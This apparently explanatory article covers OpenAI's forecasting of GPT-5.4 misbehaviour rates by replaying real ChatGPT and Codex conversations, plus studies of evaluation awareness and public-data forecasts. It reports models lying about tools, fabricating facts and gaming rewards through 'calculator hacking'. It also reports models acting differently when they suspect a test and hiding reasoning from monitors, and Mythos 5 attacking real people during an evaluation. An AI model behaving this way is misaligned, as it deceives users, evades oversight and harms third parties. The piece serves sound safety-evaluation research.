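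1. Software picks one of the user's messages at random, say the request to add a fourth contract. It keeps the conversation up to that message and removes GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches many such replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. The team fixes the instructions for a grader, the language model GPT-5 Thinking, which checks each reply for every listed kind. One is claiming to work in the background, as when a model promises the comparison in an hour but does nothing. The share of replies with this fault becomes the forecast.
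5. After release, the same grader checks replies from real conversations with GPT-5.4.

Let $X$ be the new model and $Y$ the old one. For misbehaviour of kind $c$, $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the rate when $X$ continues conversations that people began with $Y$, and $r_c(X)$ is the rate when people use $X$ itself. The forecast is simply

$$\hat r_c(X) = r_c(X \to Y)$$

The requests come from real users, so nobody has to invent tasks or simulate customers. The same grader is used for the forecast and the realised rate, which makes them comparable but hides the grader's mistakes. If it misses half of all lies about tools, both rates will be half the true rate and will still match.

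The simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues left out Enterprise accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The main results therefore apply mostly to ordinary chat.

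### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's older tests include a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether a real rate would rise or fall, counting only changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

The 13 cases come from three releases and cover only disallowed content, such as hate and sexual material. Four are from GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team made blind forecasts. Forecasts based on the simulation were right in all four cases, and those based on the prompts were right in two.

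The two methods disagreed in only 5 of the 13 cases, 3 about extremism and 2 about violent wrongdoing. No model failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so these prompts predicted no change and were counted as wrong each time. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right 8 times and the prompts 9 times.

A developer also needs to know how common a fault will be. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including these six:

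| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows what the method can do. Lies about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

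Over all 20 categories, however, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer than that assumption in 11 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change also gives a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

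The correlation between forecast and realised rates is similarly uninformative. It was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for three releases. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, it was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates were used as the forecast. Common faults tend to stay common and rare ones rare, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer in 8 of them. But a developer can't identify these categories until after release, and before then it can see only which changes the simulation predicts. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of these got the direction of the change right.

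### How blind the forecasts were

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered, meaning the team recorded them and its planned tests before seeing the results. The team recorded the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and recorded new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it first looked at the production results.

The results therefore couldn't have influenced the revised forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to release the model. The team also corrected two errors after seeing the results. One had weakened the estimates from the difficult prompts. In the other, the team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

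| Version | Closer than assuming no change | p-value | Closer than difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| After release, before seeing the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a test of the average score, and a low value means luck alone would rarely produce such an advantage. No version significantly beat the assumption of no change, and the only forecasts made before the release didn't significantly beat the difficult prompts either. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation.

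### A forecast that was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic, such as 17 × 23, and acts as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the reward used in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before that release, but they ran this check afterwards.

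For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The forecast implied that the rate would fall 85% from GPT-5.2's, whereas it actually tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the team ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. This splits the error into two factors:

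$$\frac{r_c(5.4)}{r_c(5.4\to 5.2)} = \frac{r_c(5.4)}{r_c(5.4\to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4\to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4\to 5.2)}$$

The first factor compares real use with a simulation of the same model on the same kind of conversations, so it measures errors in the simulated environment. The second keeps the model and environment the same and changes only the sample of conversations. The two factors can partly cancel each other out.

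With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. People's requests apparently changed too little between the two models to cause such a large error.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. A fault that involves a browser could easily depend on how such software connects the model to its tools. They have since fixed the difference but don't report a new forecast for GPT-5.4 with the corrected software, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

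A developer can check for environment errors before release by simulating the old model, whose real rates it already knows. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the ratio of these two rates would have raised it from 36.5 to 54.4, closer to the real rate of 63.4. But this correction isn't reliable. For non-violent wrongdoing, it would have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the real rate was 11.4.

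Forecasts also depend on which conversations are sampled. For many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would probably be better.

The method can miss rare failures, however good the environment is. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages, and it still uses targeted tests for severe risks.

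### Imitating an agent's tools

Simulating an agent is harder, because its behaviour depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original conversation. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls. Developers also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, where it could leak data or delete files.

Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They gave these sessions to GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools, much as language models imitate web services in StableToolBench and MirrorAPI. The model that played the tools had four kinds of help:

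- **The original session:** if the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same reply, including any temporary error.
- **The code from that time:** a container holds the project's files as they were, so commands that need no network can actually run.
- **Earlier tool calls:** a database from other sessions shows what each tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only access to services:** the simulator can look up real information but can't change anything.

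For instance, the container can return real results when the agent runs a project's tests, but the simulator has to make up a reply when the agent tries to message a colleague.

To measure realism, the team showed another GPT-5.4-based judge the beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation had none of the extra help, the judge wrongly picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

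As with StableToolBench, plausible replies may not match what the real tools would have returned. A person or a stronger model might also have detected differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

Comparing misbehaviour rates is more relevant. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates were similar to those in real use, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars. But this is the easiest case for the simulator, because a model repeating its own work will make many of the same calls, and the simulator can often copy the original replies. The forecast is meant to predict the behaviour of a new model, which may take a different route and require the simulator to invent more replies.

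The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't report whether it did, so they have shown that they can simulate an agent's tools convincingly, but not that the resulting forecasts are accurate. New tools are also a problem because old sessions contain no examples of how people will use them.

### When a model recognises a test

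A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the runs it identifies as tests and 5% of the others. If it identifies 60% of test runs as tests, its misbehaviour rate in the test will be 2.6%. In production, where it almost never identifies a run as a test, the rate will be close to 5%.

Williams and colleagues compared three signs that GPT-5.2 recognized it was being tested. For the first, a separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as a test or real use. For the second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). For the third, the monitor searched for any reasoning about how people were overseeing or grading it.

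| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

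The simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones, while conventional tests were easy to recognise. The separate copy often relied on simple clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column overstates how often recognition could affect behaviour, because the copy was told to look for a test and the model doing the work was not. The copy recognised the test in almost every AIME run, but the working model rarely reasoned about oversight there. On the scheming and reward-hacking tests, however, the monitors often judged that such reasoning had influenced the model's decisions.

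Models newer than GPT-5.2 may consider the possibility of a test much more often. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings on unreleased models on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and the report gives no comparable figure for real use. The 96% also can't be compared directly with the figures for GPT-5.2, which come from different tests and measures.

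Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its own audits to see whether awareness of being tested affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of Mythos 5.2 audit runs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the test results for this effect without such an estimate.

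A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. An earlier Mythos model did this and changed its behaviour, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. The low rates for simulated conversations in the last two columns therefore don't prove that GPT-5.2 didn't suspect it was being tested.

This affects the forecasts too, because the grader needs the model's reasoning to identify some kinds of misbehaviour, such as stating a fact the model knows it invented. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If a new model hides more of its reasoning than the old one, the grader could record less misbehaviour both before and after release even if the true rate has risen.

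Models can also mistake reality for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replicas of the evaluation, the model often wrongly reasoned that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Suspecting a test therefore doesn't always make a model more careful, and its stated suspicion may not be the real reason for its actions.

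### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The participants received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share what they wrote. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, and a grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

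The old WildChat conversations were less useful than recent private ones, but still informative. For the three models in the main study, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the forecasts for their five models were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts with that margin of error can distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but usually can't show whether a fault will become twice as common.

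Testing a model on old conversations can also reveal new faults. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often when tested on WildChat conversations as it did in real use, even though those conversations came from models that predate the fault.

The method worked worst for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That figure can't be an ordinary average, because they also report a mean error of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme ratios probably explain the difference. Even so, WildChat is a poor source of forecasts for agents, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist only of a greeting.

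Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the mean error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, perhaps because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

They also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found any problem. For 11 of these models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This shows only that the two tests agree, and nobody compared the ranking with production data from companies other than OpenAI. An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI's models, and repeating the work with o3 as the judge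 doesn't rule this out because o3 is also from OpenAI.

Only a developer, or someone it gives access to, can make such a forecast for an unreleased model. Governments and independent researchers can run the public version once they can use the model, but they need the developer's production figures to check the result. A company that uses agents has its own conversations, so before switching models it could replay a random sample of them with the new model, then compare the forecast with its records after the switch.

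OpenAI suggests that the same approach could predict any property of a model in use, which would include success at tasks. A few hundred randomly chosen tasks would be enough to estimate the success rate, far fewer than are needed to estimate the rate of a rare misbehaviour. But one new reply rarely shows whether an agent would have finished the job. OpenAI would have to continue each conversation to the end with simulated tools and a simulated customer, and errors in either could make the forecast wrong.
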